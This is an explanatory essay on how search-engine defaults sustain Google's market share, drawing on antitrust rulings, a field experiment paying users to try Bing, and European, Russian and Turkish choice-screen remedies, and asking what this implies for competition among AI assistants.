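# Defaults and concentration: what Google's hold on search implies for how people choose AI assistants

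## What is a default, and why compare AI assistants with search engines?

A general search engine takes a query on any subject and answers it with links and information from across the web. Google's worldwide market share has stayed between 89.81% and 92.63% every year since 2010, and was 90.42% over the first nine months of 2026. These figures come from MPG One's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)*, which averages monthly estimates from the traffic-counting firm StatCounter. Google also pays other companies to preset its search engine on their products. The US Justice Department (2026), which sued over the contracts behind those payments, puts them at more than $26 billion a year. Apple alone received about $20 billion in 2021, according to Hovenkamp's *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* (2024).

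If Google's payments to be the default search engine are well spent, being the default must lead a good number of people to keep using Google when they would otherwise use another search engine. Without that effect, the payments would make little sense, because most people seem to want Google anyway and anyone who dislikes it can switch in a settings menu.

The same question applies to AI assistants, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude that answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. If defaults decide which assistant people use, the companies that control phones and browsers may decide which one leads. That matters for competition. It also matters for oversight, because when nearly everyone uses the same assistant, its faults affect them all. Oversight here means the ability of regulators, outside researchers and users to find faults in a deployed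 assistant and have them corrected.

Google's 90% share depends on which devices and sites one counts, but Google leads either way. The 90% covers all devices worldwide, and Google is weaker on desktop computers in the US. *Market or Markets?* (Hu, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) recorded the browsing of 926 US residents in late 2020 and found that 71.8% of their general searches went to Google and 23.8% to Microsoft's Bing. The 90% also leaves out specialised sites. Google has long argued that it competes with Amazon for shopping and Expedia for travel, and that its share of this wider market is too small to make it a monopolist. To check this, Hu and colleagues sorted the searches by subject and found that in 24 of the 30 largest subject areas, people began at a Google product more than half the time.

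### Defaults and access points

A default is the option a user gets without choosing. Google's contract with Apple, as quoted in Google's appeal brief (Google, 2026), defines the default in Apple's Safari browser as the engine that answers searches automatically unless the user selects another. Users can still use other engines, and Apple even sells bookmarks on Safari's start page to Bing and Yahoo.

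Apple and Google's first agreement, in 2002, did not require Apple to make Google the default search engine or Google to share revenue. In 2005 Apple made Google the default in exchange for a share of its advertising revenue, and the current version of that deal runs through 2026.

Every default sits at an access point, a place on a device where a request begins. For search, the main access points are the bar at the top of a browser and, on Android phones, the search box on the home screen. For assistants, they are a press of the home button or a spoken wake word. In *United States v. Google LLC*, Judge Mehta (2025) found that roughly half of all US searches go through the access points covered by the disputed contracts. Hovenkamp puts the share at 70 to 80%, counting every browser and search app on which Google is the default, presumably including Google's own Chrome.

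Google's US share was 89.2% in 2020, so something like a tenth of all searches, at the least, reached it from places where Google was not the default. Windows computers are the clearest case. They come with Microsoft's Edge browser, whose default is Bing, and yet Google has 80% of searches on them, largely because people go and download Chrome. (Chrome then makes Google the default again.)

### Why people stay

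Inertia means staying with the current option for reasons other than an informed preference for it. Someone who has tried both engines and likes Google better is therefore not showing inertia. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of inertia that people tend to lump together.

A switching cost is the effort, money or lost data involved in changing providers. For example, someone who wants to change banks may dread redirecting their rent, salary and a dozen standing payments. In search, the switching cost is the effort of changing a setting. Inattention means never considering a change, even one the user would prefer. Someone may keep paying for a gym they no longer visit because they never think about cancelling, though it would take a minute. People can also hold wrong beliefs about rivals' quality. These people are paying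 attention and would willingly make the effort to switch, but they think their current choice is better, like someone who passes a new bakery every week and never tries it because they are sure the old one is better.

Allcott and colleagues put all three into one formula for the share *s* of people who end up with the engine that is not their default:

*s* = (1 − φ) × *S*(*q* − σ(1 − δ))

Here φ is the fraction of people who never pay attention and so always keep the default. Only the remaining 1 − φ can switch. For them, *q* is how much better the alternative seems than the default (negative if it seems worse), and σ is the one-off cost of switching. The weight δ is how much a person values the next two weeks relative to the present two, so multiplying σ by 1 − δ spreads the cost over the time in which the switch pays off. A patient person has a δ close to 1, so a few minutes in a menu should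 hardly deter them. Tastes also differ, and *S* is the fraction of people whose personal liking for the alternative is strong enough to make them switch.

Without any inertia, φ and σ would be zero and *q* would be the true difference in quality. A choice screen, which asks the user to pick a provider from a list, can remove φ and σ but doesn't change *q*. People who wrongly think a rival is bad will still pick the familiar name, and an observer can't tell them apart from users who are content with it.

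Such mistakes can last because a search engine is an experience good, a product whose quality people can judge only after using it. The default makes switching a nuisance, and it also determines which engine people get to know. After an experiment in which they paid Google users to try Bing, Allcott and colleagues came to regard this second effect as the main source of the default's power.

Economists say that customers who use several competing providers "multihome" and those who use only one "single-home". Hovenkamp treats advertisers as multihomers, because they often buy space on more than one engine, and searchers as single-homers. The data support this fairly well, since only 6.6% of the users whom Allcott and colleagues tracked made more than a tenth of their searches on an engine other than their default. Multihomers find out when a rival improves, but single-homers may not hear of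 it for years.

### The 2024 ruling and Google's answer

In August 2024 Mehta ruled that Google is a monopolist and had broken Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the US law against monopolisation. A company may lawfully win a monopoly with a better product, but Mehta objected to Google's exclusive contracts with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers, which kept rivals from the most efficient way of reaching users for years at a time. Mehta later summarised the findings, saying that the contracts closed off much of the market to rivals, deprived them of user queries, discouraged investment in search and let Google raise the price of text ads. Google then used the profits from those ads to pay for the next round of contracts.

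The finding about queries explains how a small nudge might produce a large share. Search engines improve by learning from what their users do. In Hovenkamp's model, if advertising levels stay equal, a default shifts a fraction σ / [2(*t* − η)] of all users towards the preset engine. As before, σ is the switching cost; *t* measures how far people's tastes differ, and η measures how much an engine improves as it gains users. If *t* is 1 and σ is 0.05, the default moves 2.5% of users when there is no learning (η = 0) and 12.5% when η is 0.8. The effect grows because everyone who stays makes the preset engine slightly better and its rival slightly worse, which sways the next person. Whether learning is anywhere near that strong in practice is disputed, and Google maintains that the returns to extra data are modest.

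Google's broader answer is that people choose it for its quality. Its vice president for regulatory affairs, Mulholland (2026), wrote in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that people use Google "because they want to, not because they're forced to". Google also argues that rivals are "only a click away", a phrase that goes back to its co-founder Larry Page.

Good evidence supports Google's side. Mehta called its search engine the best in the industry. Microsoft offered Apple 100% of the advertising revenue if Bing became Safari's default. According to Google's account of the trial record, Apple still expected to earn less, partly because users would abandon Bing and partly because Bing was worse at selling ads. On the other side, the Justice Department cites testimony from Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services business. He called it a well-documented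 fact that "people very rarely switch defaults", though he had an obvious interest in saying so. He also testified that one of the most popular queries on Bing is "Google.com".

The payments are also evidence that defaults influence users, though they are hard to interpret. Hovenkamp reasons that nobody would spend so much on a default position that users could easily ignore. Google can reply that the company with the best product keeps the most customers and so can always afford the highest bid. Chen and Schwartz (2025), in *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions*, doubt that this argument works for search. Virtually everyone uses a search engine, so the default position brings either bidder about the same number of extra users, and its value to each bidder depends on how much money it can make from them.

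Their example of a default that plainly moved people is Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer, in the 1990s. Its share rose from 20% to 90% at internet providers that distributed it as the default, and from 20% to 30% at the others. Downloading a second browser over a telephone line was slow, so the case shows only that defaults can be powerful when switching is hard. The effect might be weaker today, but this case alone doesn't establish that.

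[Correction to the last sentence above, which came out garbled. It should read: "But downloading a second browser over a telephone line was slow, so the case establishes only that defaults can be powerful when leaving is hard."]

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Apple's refusal suggests that many users would abandon a default they disliked, and Google's payments suggest that many would keep a tolerable one, but neither shows what share of users would do so. The ruling is under appeal, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that both sides asked in October 2026 for oral argument as soon as 9 December.

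### Three ways to reach an assistant

By the time Mehta turned to remedies in 2025, tens of millions of people were asking chatbots for information they had previously looked up with a search engine. People reach these assistants in different ways, and defaults play a different role in each.

Some people hear about ChatGPT or Claude and seek it out by downloading the app or typing in the address. Inertia cannot explain that first visit, though it may well keep them using the assistant afterwards.

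Others find an assistant preset on a device. Google has been turning its older voice assistant into the Gemini Assistant, which comes preloaded on certain Android devices. This is the closest parallel to Safari's search bar, though an installed app is not necessarily a default. Perplexity, a start-up whose product answers questions using web sources, has a deal for Motorola to preload its app on new phones. Mehta noted that the app will not be on the home screen and cannot be opened with a wake word, so the phone's owner still has to look for it.

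The remaining route is AI inside a product people already use. Since 2024 Google has shown AI Overviews, written by a language model, on its search results pages, and it has since added AI Mode, where people ask longer questions than in ordinary search. Colorlib's compilation of statistics for 2026 lists 2.5 billion users of AI Overviews and 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT. The comparison is a poor guide to what people prefer, because an ordinary Google search can bring up an AI Overview without the person deciding to use an assistant.

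### Is search a good guide?

AI assistants are compared with search engines because the two markets have much in common. Chatbots retrieve information, as search engines do. Google competes in both markets, and it has signed distribution or promotion agreements for Gemini with Samsung, Motorola and Lenovo, whose devices people already use to search. An assistant is also an experience good, at least for people who have never tried the alternatives. The Justice Department fears that Google will use its search profits to suppress new AI rivals before they can threaten it. Google responds that products like ChatGPT are thriving without a court's help.

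There are reasons to doubt the comparison, however. People use assistants to write text, generate code and make images, none of which a traditional search engine does. The economics may also differ. Only about 20% of Google's queries are commercial, and the ads on those queries pay for the defaults. Mehta found in 2025 that commercial queries were not yet a common use of chatbots, so a default position may be worth less for an assistant than for a search engine, or may be worth as much for other reasons. The leader, ChatGPT, grew without being preset, and many people use more than one assistant, which should make them less likely to keep wrong beliefs about rivals. Quality also changes quickly, and Mehta described "constant jockeying for a lead".

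Other differences could make people less likely to switch assistants than search engines. Starting to use a new search engine takes almost no effort, while an assistant that holds months of a person's conversations and files could be hard to leave. And someone who uses several assistants may still bring most of their tasks to one and open the others only occasionally.

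## How much of Google's share comes from being the default?

On US desktop computers, Google handles about 89% of the searches that go to either Google or Bing. If everyone knew both engines, paid attention to the choice and could switch without effort, it would handle about 76%. This 13-point difference, from a field experiment that Allcott and colleagues ran in spring 2024, is the best available estimate of what Google gains there from inertia. Both sides of the antitrust case can use the result, because Google would keep a large majority but Bing's share would more than double, from 11% to 24%.

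This estimate required an experiment, because traffic figures alone don't show why people stay with Google. Allcott and colleagues asked some people to choose a search engine, paid others to try Bing, and changed the default for a third group without intervening further.

### How the experiment worked

The participants came from Prolific, an online panel of people who take surveys for money. They had to be US adults using Chrome (where Google is the default) or Microsoft's Edge (where Bing is) on a desktop or laptop. To identify their browser's search engine, they typed "potato" into the address bar and reported where it took them.

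2,354 people installed a browser extension that logged their searches for the next two months. It also collected their searches from the previous 20 days, so the researchers could see what people did before they heard of the study. Everyone who stayed to the end earned $25, plus any bonus. Allcott and colleagues then left out people who searched very little, had no clear main engine or dropped out early. That left 1,461 people, of whom 96% were Google users.

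They assigned the Google users at random to four groups:

| Group | People | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Saw instructions for changing their bookmarks |
| Active choice | 149 | Had to pick a default, with step-by-step help in changing the setting |
| Two-day switch | 136 | Got an offer of $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and no instructions after that |
| Two-week switch | 1,059 | Got an offer of $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then had to pick a default |

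To earn the bonus, people had to make at least 90% of their searches on Bing during the paid period. The two-week group knew from the start that the researchers would remind them how to switch back, so nobody in that group needed to refuse the money for fear of getting stuck with Bing.

The 65 Bing users were too few to split into four groups, so about half had to actively choose a search engine and the rest were offered $10 to use Google for two weeks.

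Comparing the groups separates the reasons people stay with Google. If they stay because changing a setting is a nuisance, or because they never think about it, the active-choice group should move to Bing and the control group should not. The two-week group also ended with an active choice, but by then most of its members had used Bing, so any difference from the active-choice group must come from that experience. The two-day group had also tried Bing, but its members had to remember to change back.

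### Asking people to choose

Having to choose made almost no difference to Google users, only 1.2% of whom moved to Bing. That is about two people in a group of 149, so the exact figure is imprecise, but a large effect is unlikely. Among the Chrome users in the group, Bing ended up with 2.6% of searches, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so the plausible upper limit is around 5%. The result fits what happened when Google had to show a choice screen on Android phones in the European Union. Active choice also had only a small effect in an earlier survey experiment by Omar Vásquez Duque, which Allcott and colleagues cite.

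Bing users were more likely to switch, with 14% moving to Google when they had to choose. That is again only a handful of people in a group of 32, but the result makes sense. Most people prefer Google, so a Bing default is more likely than a Google default to give people a search engine they wouldn't have chosen. A choice screen on every computer, including those that now come with Bing, might therefore raise Google's share slightly.

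In Hovenkamp's theoretical model, a dominant firm's default usually harms consumers when it covers most of the market, but a smaller rival's narrow default can encourage entry and investment. He therefore doubts that regulators should abolish defaults altogether.

This is good evidence for Google's claim that people use it because they want to. But the evidence is weaker because nearly everyone in the active-choice group was comparing an engine they used every day with one they hardly knew.

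### Paying people to try Bing

When the offer was $10, 58% of Google users switched to Bing for the two weeks. The payments then stopped and everyone had to choose a default again, with the same help as the active-choice group. Of those who had switched, 33% stayed with Bing.

They did not switch back afterwards. In the last week of the experiment, Bing had 22% of searches in the whole two-week group, including people who had turned the offer down, compared with 2.5% in the active-choice group.

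Their opinion of Bing relative to Google also improved. Before the switch, people rated the two engines on a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better), and those who went on to accept the $10 gave an average of −1.43 for overall quality. Two weeks later the average had risen by 0.53, a little over a third of the way to "about the same". Ratings of Bing's page features and its AI chat rose more. Most of these people still thought Google was better.

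In an exit survey that allowed more than one reason, 66% of those who stayed with Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. Only 5% said they had always wanted to use Bing but had never got round to switching.

The second answer matters because getting used to a product is different from discovering that it is good. Allcott and colleagues can't fully separate the two. When they reran their calculations assuming that people had formed a habit and learned nothing about quality, the effects on market share were mostly similar. But if a new habit replaces the old one, inertia accounts for about 9 points of Google's share instead of 13.

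Another worry is that people who had just taken $10 from the researchers might have picked Bing to be agreeable, and then never thought about it again. But Bing users who took money to try Google were no more likely to end up there than those who simply had to choose. Google's share was 16% in the paid group and 18% in the other. If money or politeness made people stay, it should have kept more of the paid Bing users on Google. With about 30 people in each group, this is reassuring but not conclusive. The more likely explanation for the result is that Bing users already knew what Google was like.

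### What did Google users think Bing was like?

Another part of the experiment gives an idea of how low their expectations were. For half of the people with the $10 offer, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results, so that the best link on each page appeared at the bottom. People behaved as if they had noticed something was wrong, clicking on the top link 15 percentage points less often, from a baseline of about 24%.

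People who used the normal version of Bing raised their rating of its links by about 0.26. Those who used the scrambled version, which listed results in reverse order, lowered theirs by about 0.14, so they had expected Bing to be only slightly better than that.

Even so, the scrambling had little effect on which engine people chose at the end. It cut Bing's share by an estimated 3.4 points (standard error 2.9), so the true effect could be zero or as much as 9 points. Removing most of the ads from Bing's pages had no clear effect either. Allcott and colleagues note that Google's internal experiments, disclosed in the court case, similarly suggested that Google could make its results noticeably worse without losing much revenue.

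This counts against the simplest version of Google's argument, that people pick the engine with the best results. Most people prefer Google, some of them strongly, but the relevance of the links seems to explain less of that preference than one might expect.

People's responses to the payments show how much their preferences vary. During the two paid weeks, an offer of $1 was enough to give Bing 31% of the group's searches. Bing got 64% with an offer of $10 and 74% with $25, so about a quarter of searches stayed with Google even then.

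### Changing the default and leaving people alone

The two-day group most closely resembles people whose phone or browser comes with a new default. Of every 100 Google users offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, about 81 accept. After that, they are free to switch back.

Many of those who accept the switch to Bing gradually return to Google. After one week, 66% are still on Bing, falling to 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. By then, about 37 of the original 100 people are using Bing, 44 have gone back to Google, and 19 never left Google.

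In the exit survey, 38% of people who had kept Bing said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort. Applied to the 37 still using Bing, that makes about 14 who prefer it, 16 who forgot or found switching too much effort, and 7 who gave neither reason.

People's accounts of their own laziness may not be reliable, but their behaviour gives a similar number. Bing's share settled at about 40% in the two-day group, where nobody had to choose again, and at 22% in the two-week group, where everybody did. The gap of 18 points is close to the 16 people in 100 who admitted to forgetting or not bothering. (The match is partly luck, since more people accepted the two-day offer than the two-week one.)

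A default can therefore keep many people who would rather use something else. Google's default mostly doesn't work this way, because few Google users want to switch. Allcott and colleagues conclude that Google pays more to keep people from trying other search engines than to keep those who already want to leave.

For AI assistants, this suggests that a default should matter most when the preset assistant is the only one a person has ever used.

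### The model and its estimates

To work out what would happen under other arrangements, Allcott and colleagues fitted the model behind their formula for market share. In that model, someone who pays attention leaves the default only if

*q* + *x* > σ(1 − δ)

As before, *q* is how much better the alternative seems than the default, and σ(1 − δ) is the switching cost spread over time. The new term, *x*, is how much more this person likes the alternative than the median user does.

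Suppose Bing seems $3 worse than Google to the median user over two weeks. Someone who likes Bing $1 more than the median user still finds it $2 worse, and stays with Google even if switching is free. Someone who likes Bing $3.05 more finds it 5 cents better, and will switch if the switching cost is below 5 cents per two weeks. Most Google users value Bing well below Google, so the switching cost makes no difference to their choice.

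Each estimate comes from comparing groups. The difference between the control and active-choice groups gives the switching cost, and since hardly anyone switched, the cost must be small. Spreading it over time, Allcott and colleagues put it at 0.4 cents every two weeks, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to 3.4 cents. For a patient person, who discounts the future by 5% a year, that corresponds to a one-off cost of about $2, which sounds about right for a few minutes in a settings menu. The cost is negligible only in that it rarely changes an attentive person's decision.

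The gap between the two-day and two-week groups gives an estimate of inattention. An estimated 34% of people never pay attention to which search engine they use, with a confidence interval from 20% to 41%. The others have an 82% chance of considering which one to use in any two-week period.

A third of people never think about their search engine, but forcing them to think about it changes almost nothing, because inattention only matters for people who would switch if they paid attention. Very few Google users who have never tried Bing would switch. After the researchers moved people to Bing, many would have liked to go back, so inattention began to matter a lot.

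Comparing the active-choice and two-week groups gives the effect of experience. Before trying Bing, the median Chrome user would need $3.20 to use it for two weeks. Afterwards, the figure is $2.99. A change of 21 cents can move a fifth of users because many are nearly indifferent, as the $1 offer had already shown. The confidence interval for this change is wide, from 4 to 58 cents, and several of the results below depend on the estimate.

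### What would happen under other rules?

Allcott and colleagues then adjusted the mix of Chrome and Edge users to match the US desktop market and used the model to simulate a series of changes. The last column of the table gives the average benefit or loss to users, in dollars.

| Simulated change | Google's share | Effect per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | $0 |
| No inertia of any kind | 75.8% | +$5.92 |
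| Active choice for everyone | 89.1% | +$5.47 |
| Correct beliefs about quality only | 79.7% | +$0.32 |
| Choice screen on Chrome | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing as the default everywhere | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen on Chrome | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| Google shares its click data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |

Correcting people's beliefs lowers Google's share by 9 percentage points, while making everyone choose a search engine doesn't lower it at all. Doing both lowers it by 13 points, more than the two effects added together. The extra drop comes from people who would like Bing if they knew it but don't notice that they have a choice, so they switch only when both obstacles are removed.

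Almost all of the $5.92 goes to Edge users, who gain about $42 a year each, while Chrome users gain 61 cents. In this model, defaults most harm people who would much rather use Google but are stuck with Bing. The $42 figure is very uncertain because the experiment had fewer than 70 Edge users.

A choice screen on Chrome, like the one Android got after the European Commission's 2018 decision, would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points, because most people would choose Google, as they did in the experiment.

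Making Bing the default on every browser has by far the largest effect. Of 100 Chrome users, 34 never pay attention and would stay with Bing. The other 66 would try it, and about 18% of them, or 12 people, would keep it, giving Bing 46 of the 100. Across the whole desktop market, its share would rise by 39 points.

Most of those 34 people would be worse off, and a few much worse off, which is why the average user loses $73 a year. This estimate depends heavily on how much the keenest Google users value Google, and the experiment never offered more than $25. Allcott and colleagues therefore assume that nobody values the difference at more than $25 for two weeks. If they raise the limit to $50, the average loss grows to $110 a year.

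The 39-point figure also depends on how the model treats heavy searchers, who seem to pay more attention to which search engine they use. When Allcott and colleagues fitted the model separately to light and heavy searchers and gave heavy searchers more weight, Google kept 63% of the market with Bing as the default, instead of 50%, and Bing's gain fell to 26 points.

Allcott and colleagues say this simulation approximates what would happen if a court stopped Google from paying for defaults, since Bing would probably outbid everyone else. That seems too strong for desktop computers, because Google owns Chrome and a ban on paying other companies would not by itself change Chrome's default.

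How much of Google's share comes from being the default depends on the alternative. Compared with a market where people choose freely and know what they are choosing, Google gains about 13 percentage points from inertia, though some of that may come from Bing's poor reputation and have little to do with defaults. Compared with a market where Bing is the default, Google gains up to 39 points. Both numbers help explain why Google pays so much for the default position, which another search engine would take if Google stopped paying.

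Allcott and colleagues' own proposal is the delayed choice screen, which would make Bing the default on a new browser for two weeks and then require the user to choose a search engine. Google's share would fall by 15 points, about as much as if inertia disappeared, and users would on average lose nothing. They admit that it would be hard to put into practice. A regulator would have to make millions of people use an engine that most of them like less, each time they bought a computer, in the hope that a minority would like it more than they expected. But if people lose their old habit as they form a new one, the average user would be $2.30 a year worse off.

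In another simulation, Google keeps a 52% share even when Bing pays people $10 every two weeks to use it. The earlier results therefore don't mean that Bing could win the market by trying harder to get noticed.

### Would Google's data help Bing?

The last row of the table concerns the feedback loop in Hovenkamp's model, where strong learning from users made the effect of a default five times as large. When Allcott and colleagues let quality respond to market share, the effects of the other changes grew by only about 1%.

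The researchers used Bing's own records to measure how much additional data improves search results. They tracked 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing in January 2022 for a year, to see how often people clicked on the top result as searches accumulated. Each doubling of the number of searches improved the click rate by about the same amount, so the first hundred searches for a term help much more than the next hundred. If Bing had as much data as Google, its click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

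Such a small improvement would attract few people even if they knew about it, and most Google users would never find out, so Google's share in the simulation stays at 88.9%. The result doesn't change when Allcott and colleagues assume the strongest response to quality that their data allow.

They rightly call this part of the work more speculative than the rest. They use new search terms to draw conclusions about all searches, and they assume that extra data can affect clicks only by changing which results Bing shows. They also leave out other advantages of size, such as spreading the cost of indexing the web over more users. A rival with good data might also invest more or build something new, which a model of two existing search engines can't capture. There is reasonably good evidence that Google's click data would not do much for Bing as it exists today, but there is less evidence about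 what the data would do for a new company.

### How far can one generalise?

The experiment covers only desktop computers, because parts of it would not work on phones. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that switching could be harder on phones and in the search bars built into Windows, Android and iOS. The participants also had detailed instructions for changing their settings, which people don't normally get.

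The participants were also not typical Americans. Their average age was 36, compared with 48 for US adults, and 58% had a college degree, compared with 33%. Giving more weight to under-represented groups raises the estimated effect of inertia from 13 to 17 points. Weighting can't correct for the fact that everyone in the sample takes surveys for money. These people may respond more readily than others to a $10 offer, and they are probably better at finding a settings menu.

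The assumption about how fast people learn matters at least as much. If they learn only half of what there is to know about Bing in two weeks, the effect of inertia rises to 19 points. The assumption about habits gives 9 points, so the range is roughly 9 to 19, and Google stays well ahead throughout it.

The study's most important limit for the comparison with AI assistants is that it left out many people who use more than one product. Participants had to use a single browser on their computer, a requirement that alone excluded about a quarter of the applicants on Chrome or Edge. The researchers also dropped people whose main search engine was unclear. These rules partly explain the very low rate of multihoming in the data, and the experiment can't show how a default affects someone who already switches between several services.

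The researchers have ties to both Google and Microsoft. Allcott and colleagues disclose that three of the five, Allcott, Castillo and Musolff, used to work at Microsoft Research, and that Bing supplied the search records. Gentzkow has consulted for Google on litigation and belonged to a research group partly funded by Microsoft. The trial's public registration, *Default Effects in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2024), lists the lead investigator's affiliation as Microsoft Research.

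The study also had safeguards. The researchers registered the trial and filed a plan with mock-ups of the main tables before collecting any data, and the paper has passed peer review at the *American Economic Review*. In a summary for ProMarket, a site about competition policy, they state that Microsoft had no right to review the paper. Not all of the findings favor Microsoft. People underrate Bing, but some of its own users would leave if they had to choose, and the click data Microsoft might be expected to ask for would barely help.

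## What happened when search defaults were changed in the real world?

Competition authorities in Europe, Russia and Turkey have each made Google give up some of its control over search defaults on Android phones. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, estimate that Google's share of mobile searches then fell by less than 1 percentage point in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), but by more than 10 points in both Russia and Turkey.

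These cases cover phones, whole populations and periods of several years, which the Bing field experiment did not. But nobody assigned the changes to countries at random, so it is harder to tell what effects they caused.

### What Europeans saw

In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for bundling its app store, search app and Chrome browser when it offered them to phone makers. That October, Google began to let manufacturers in Europe license the search app and Chrome separately. Google's share of searches did not visibly change. Decarolis and colleagues suspect, in the online appendix to their 2025 article, that manufacturers kept installing both because Google still paid them to.

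The choice screen followed in March 2020. Anyone setting up a new Android phone or tablet in the EEA or the UK had to pick one of four search engines. The engine they picked became the default in the home screen search box and in Chrome, and the device prompted them to download that engine's app.

Google always had one of the four places on the screen. Its rivals bid for the other three every quarter in each country, stating how much they would pay Google each time someone chose them. The three highest bidders won the places, and each paid the fourth-highest bid for every user who chose it. If the top four bids were €4, €3, €2 and €1, the three winners would each pay Google €1 per user.

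The economist Michael Ostrovsky pointed out that this kind of auction favours search engines that make a lot of money from each user, whether or not people like them. A search engine that shows few ads or collects little data can't afford to bid much. DuckDuckGo, Ecosia and three other rivals complained, and in September 2021 Google scrapped the auction. The new screen was free to join and listed up to twelve search engines, with the five most popular in each country at the top.

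The new design doesn't seem to have made much difference. In an earlier version of the study, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2023) predicted that always showing Google's largest local rival would cut Google's share by about 3 points. The free screen always showed that rival, but Decarolis and colleagues found no matching drop by the end of 2021. They could have missed a slow effect, because the new design was only four months old and only people with new phones had seen it.

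### Separating the effect from other changes

Google's share moves around even when nobody touches the defaults. Decarolis and colleagues therefore compared each place with countries where the rules had stayed the same, using StatCounter's monthly estimates of mobile searches. Their basic equation for Google's share in country *c* and month *t* is, in slightly simplified form:

*Google*(*c*, *t*) = λ(*c*) + γ(*t*) + β × *Changed*(*c*, *t*) + ε(*c*, *t*)

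λ is Google's usual share in the country, and γ is the change in share common to all countries that month. *Changed* is 1 once the new rules apply in that country and 0 otherwise, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. β is the effect of the new rules, measured as the change in Google's share beyond what happened elsewhere.

A simple version of the comparison needs only subtraction. The figures below come from the 2023 version of the study and are averages over the 18 months before and after each change. The comparison countries are other European countries.

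| Place | Google's share before | Google's share after | Change | Change in comparison countries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEA | 98.50% | 98.19% | −0.31 | −0.16 | −0.15 |
| Russia | 67.07% | 57.99% | −9.08 | +0.69 | −9.77 |
| Turkey | 96.82% | 86.54% | −10.28 | +0.41 | −10.69 |

The full estimates use more years and several sets of comparison countries. The effect is large in Russia and Turkey with every set, but it is so small in the EEA that the choice of set matters. In the 2023 version, the EEA estimates ranged from about 0.6 to 1.4 points.

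The higher figures for the EEA are probably overestimates. In the same version, the choice screen appeared to raise the share of Yandex, a Russian search engine, by 1.2 points, although its average share in the EEA rose only from 0.13% to 0.20%. Nearly all of the apparent gain must therefore come from Yandex losing share in the comparison countries. If those users switched to Google, Google's share rose in those countries, which makes its small decline in the EEA look larger than it was. When Decarolis and colleagues later used a shorter period and analyzed the two European screens separately, they no longer found a statistically significant gain for Yandex. The published estimate of less than 1 point is more plausible.

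### Why was the effect larger in Russia?

After Google settled a long antitrust dispute in Russia in April 2017, Chrome began showing Android users there a screen where they could choose Yandex, Google or Mail.ru as their default search engine, according to Fortune's *Google Is Suggesting Other Search Engines for Russian Android Users* (2017). Yandex's share of mobile searches rose from 31% to 40% on average over the following 18 months, and by July 2019 it nearly equaled Google's.

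The design of the choice screens partly explains the difference. Russia offered the choice to people who already owned an Android phone as well as to buyers of new ones, while Europe offered it only to buyers of new phones. Yandex also appeared on every Russian screen. In Europe, search engines had to bid for places, and Google's largest rival in each country won one only 1.4 times on average between March 2020 and August 2021.

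Yandex's popularity probably matters more. Yandex already had almost a third of mobile searches in Russia, so people who saw its name on the screen knew what they were choosing. In most of Europe, Google's largest rival had around 1% or less.

Decarolis and colleagues estimated what would have happened if every Android user in the EEA had seen the choice screen. They combined market shares with phone sales data to infer how many people had actually seen it and how often those people chose Google. By their estimate, about 95% did, compared with the 98% who used Google anyway. Showing the screen to everyone would therefore have reduced Google's share among Android users by about 3 points, far less than it fell in Russia. This calculation comes from the 2023 version of the paper, whose estimates for Europe were higher than the final ones, so even 3 points may be too high.

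They also looked at which search engines gained most across the three places. They used an engine's share on desktop computers, where people more often choose their own search engine, as a measure of how well people knew it. Each additional percentage point of desktop share was associated with a gain of about 0.38 percentage points on phones. Neither an engine's privacy protections nor its being a local company made a detectable difference.

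Desktop share is a rough measure of familiarity, because it also reflects how good people think an engine is. Bing was an exception in that its desktop share did not predict gains on phones, perhaps because many of its desktop users have it only as the default in Edge. People who have used a search engine without choosing it may not be much more likely to choose it later.

The Russian result also has weaknesses. It comes from a single country, and the settlement that created the choice screen also stopped Google from demanding exclusivity on Android phones and from restricting the preinstallation of rival apps. The data can't separate the effects of these changes. The timing is also uncertain. The study dates the choice screen on existing phones to April 2017, when Google's share began to fall, but Fortune reported that the Chrome prompt arrived only in early August. If Fortune is right,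 something else must have started the decline.

Decarolis and colleagues checked several measures of anti-American feeling to see whether rising hostility to the United States could explain Google's losses in Russia and Turkey, but the measures did not track the losses.

### Turkey changed the contracts

Turkey's competition authority ordered Google to let manufacturers put other search engines on the home screen and make them the default. Yandex's share of mobile searches then rose from 2.8% to 12.2%, although users never saw a choice screen. A rival can therefore gain a lot of users without being popular beforehand.

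In Turkey, unlike in Europe, a large manufacturer used its new freedom. Huawei made Yandex the default in its browser and in the home-screen search bar on phones that used Huawei's own mobile services. Google's service in Turkey also got worse because Google withdrew its shopping comparison tool after another ruling, while Yandex expanded.

The deal with Huawei may have helped Yandex hold or extend its gains in Turkey, but it can't explain most of the early ones. Google's share began to fall soon after Turkey's competition authority announced its decision in September 2018. In the 2023 version of the study, the main estimate for Turkey stops in February 2020 and already shows a drop of about 11 points. Google submitted its final contracts that January, and Yandex didn't announce the Huawei deal until May. Yandex had also been courting other manufacturers, which may account for some of the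 early gains, but the cause of the decline remains unclear.

### When companies change the default themselves

The US court had no American choice screen to study, but in his 2024 opinion Mehta considered several cases of browser makers setting their own defaults. In 2014 Mozilla replaced Google with Yahoo as the default search engine in its Firefox browser in the US. Many users switched back to Google, and Mozilla made Google the default again in 2017.

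Google treats this as proof that people reject a default they dislike. It is good evidence that some do, but most Firefox users had installed a browser that did not come with their computer, so they were probably quicker than other people to change a setting. There was also no comparison group of similar users who kept Google as their default throughout.

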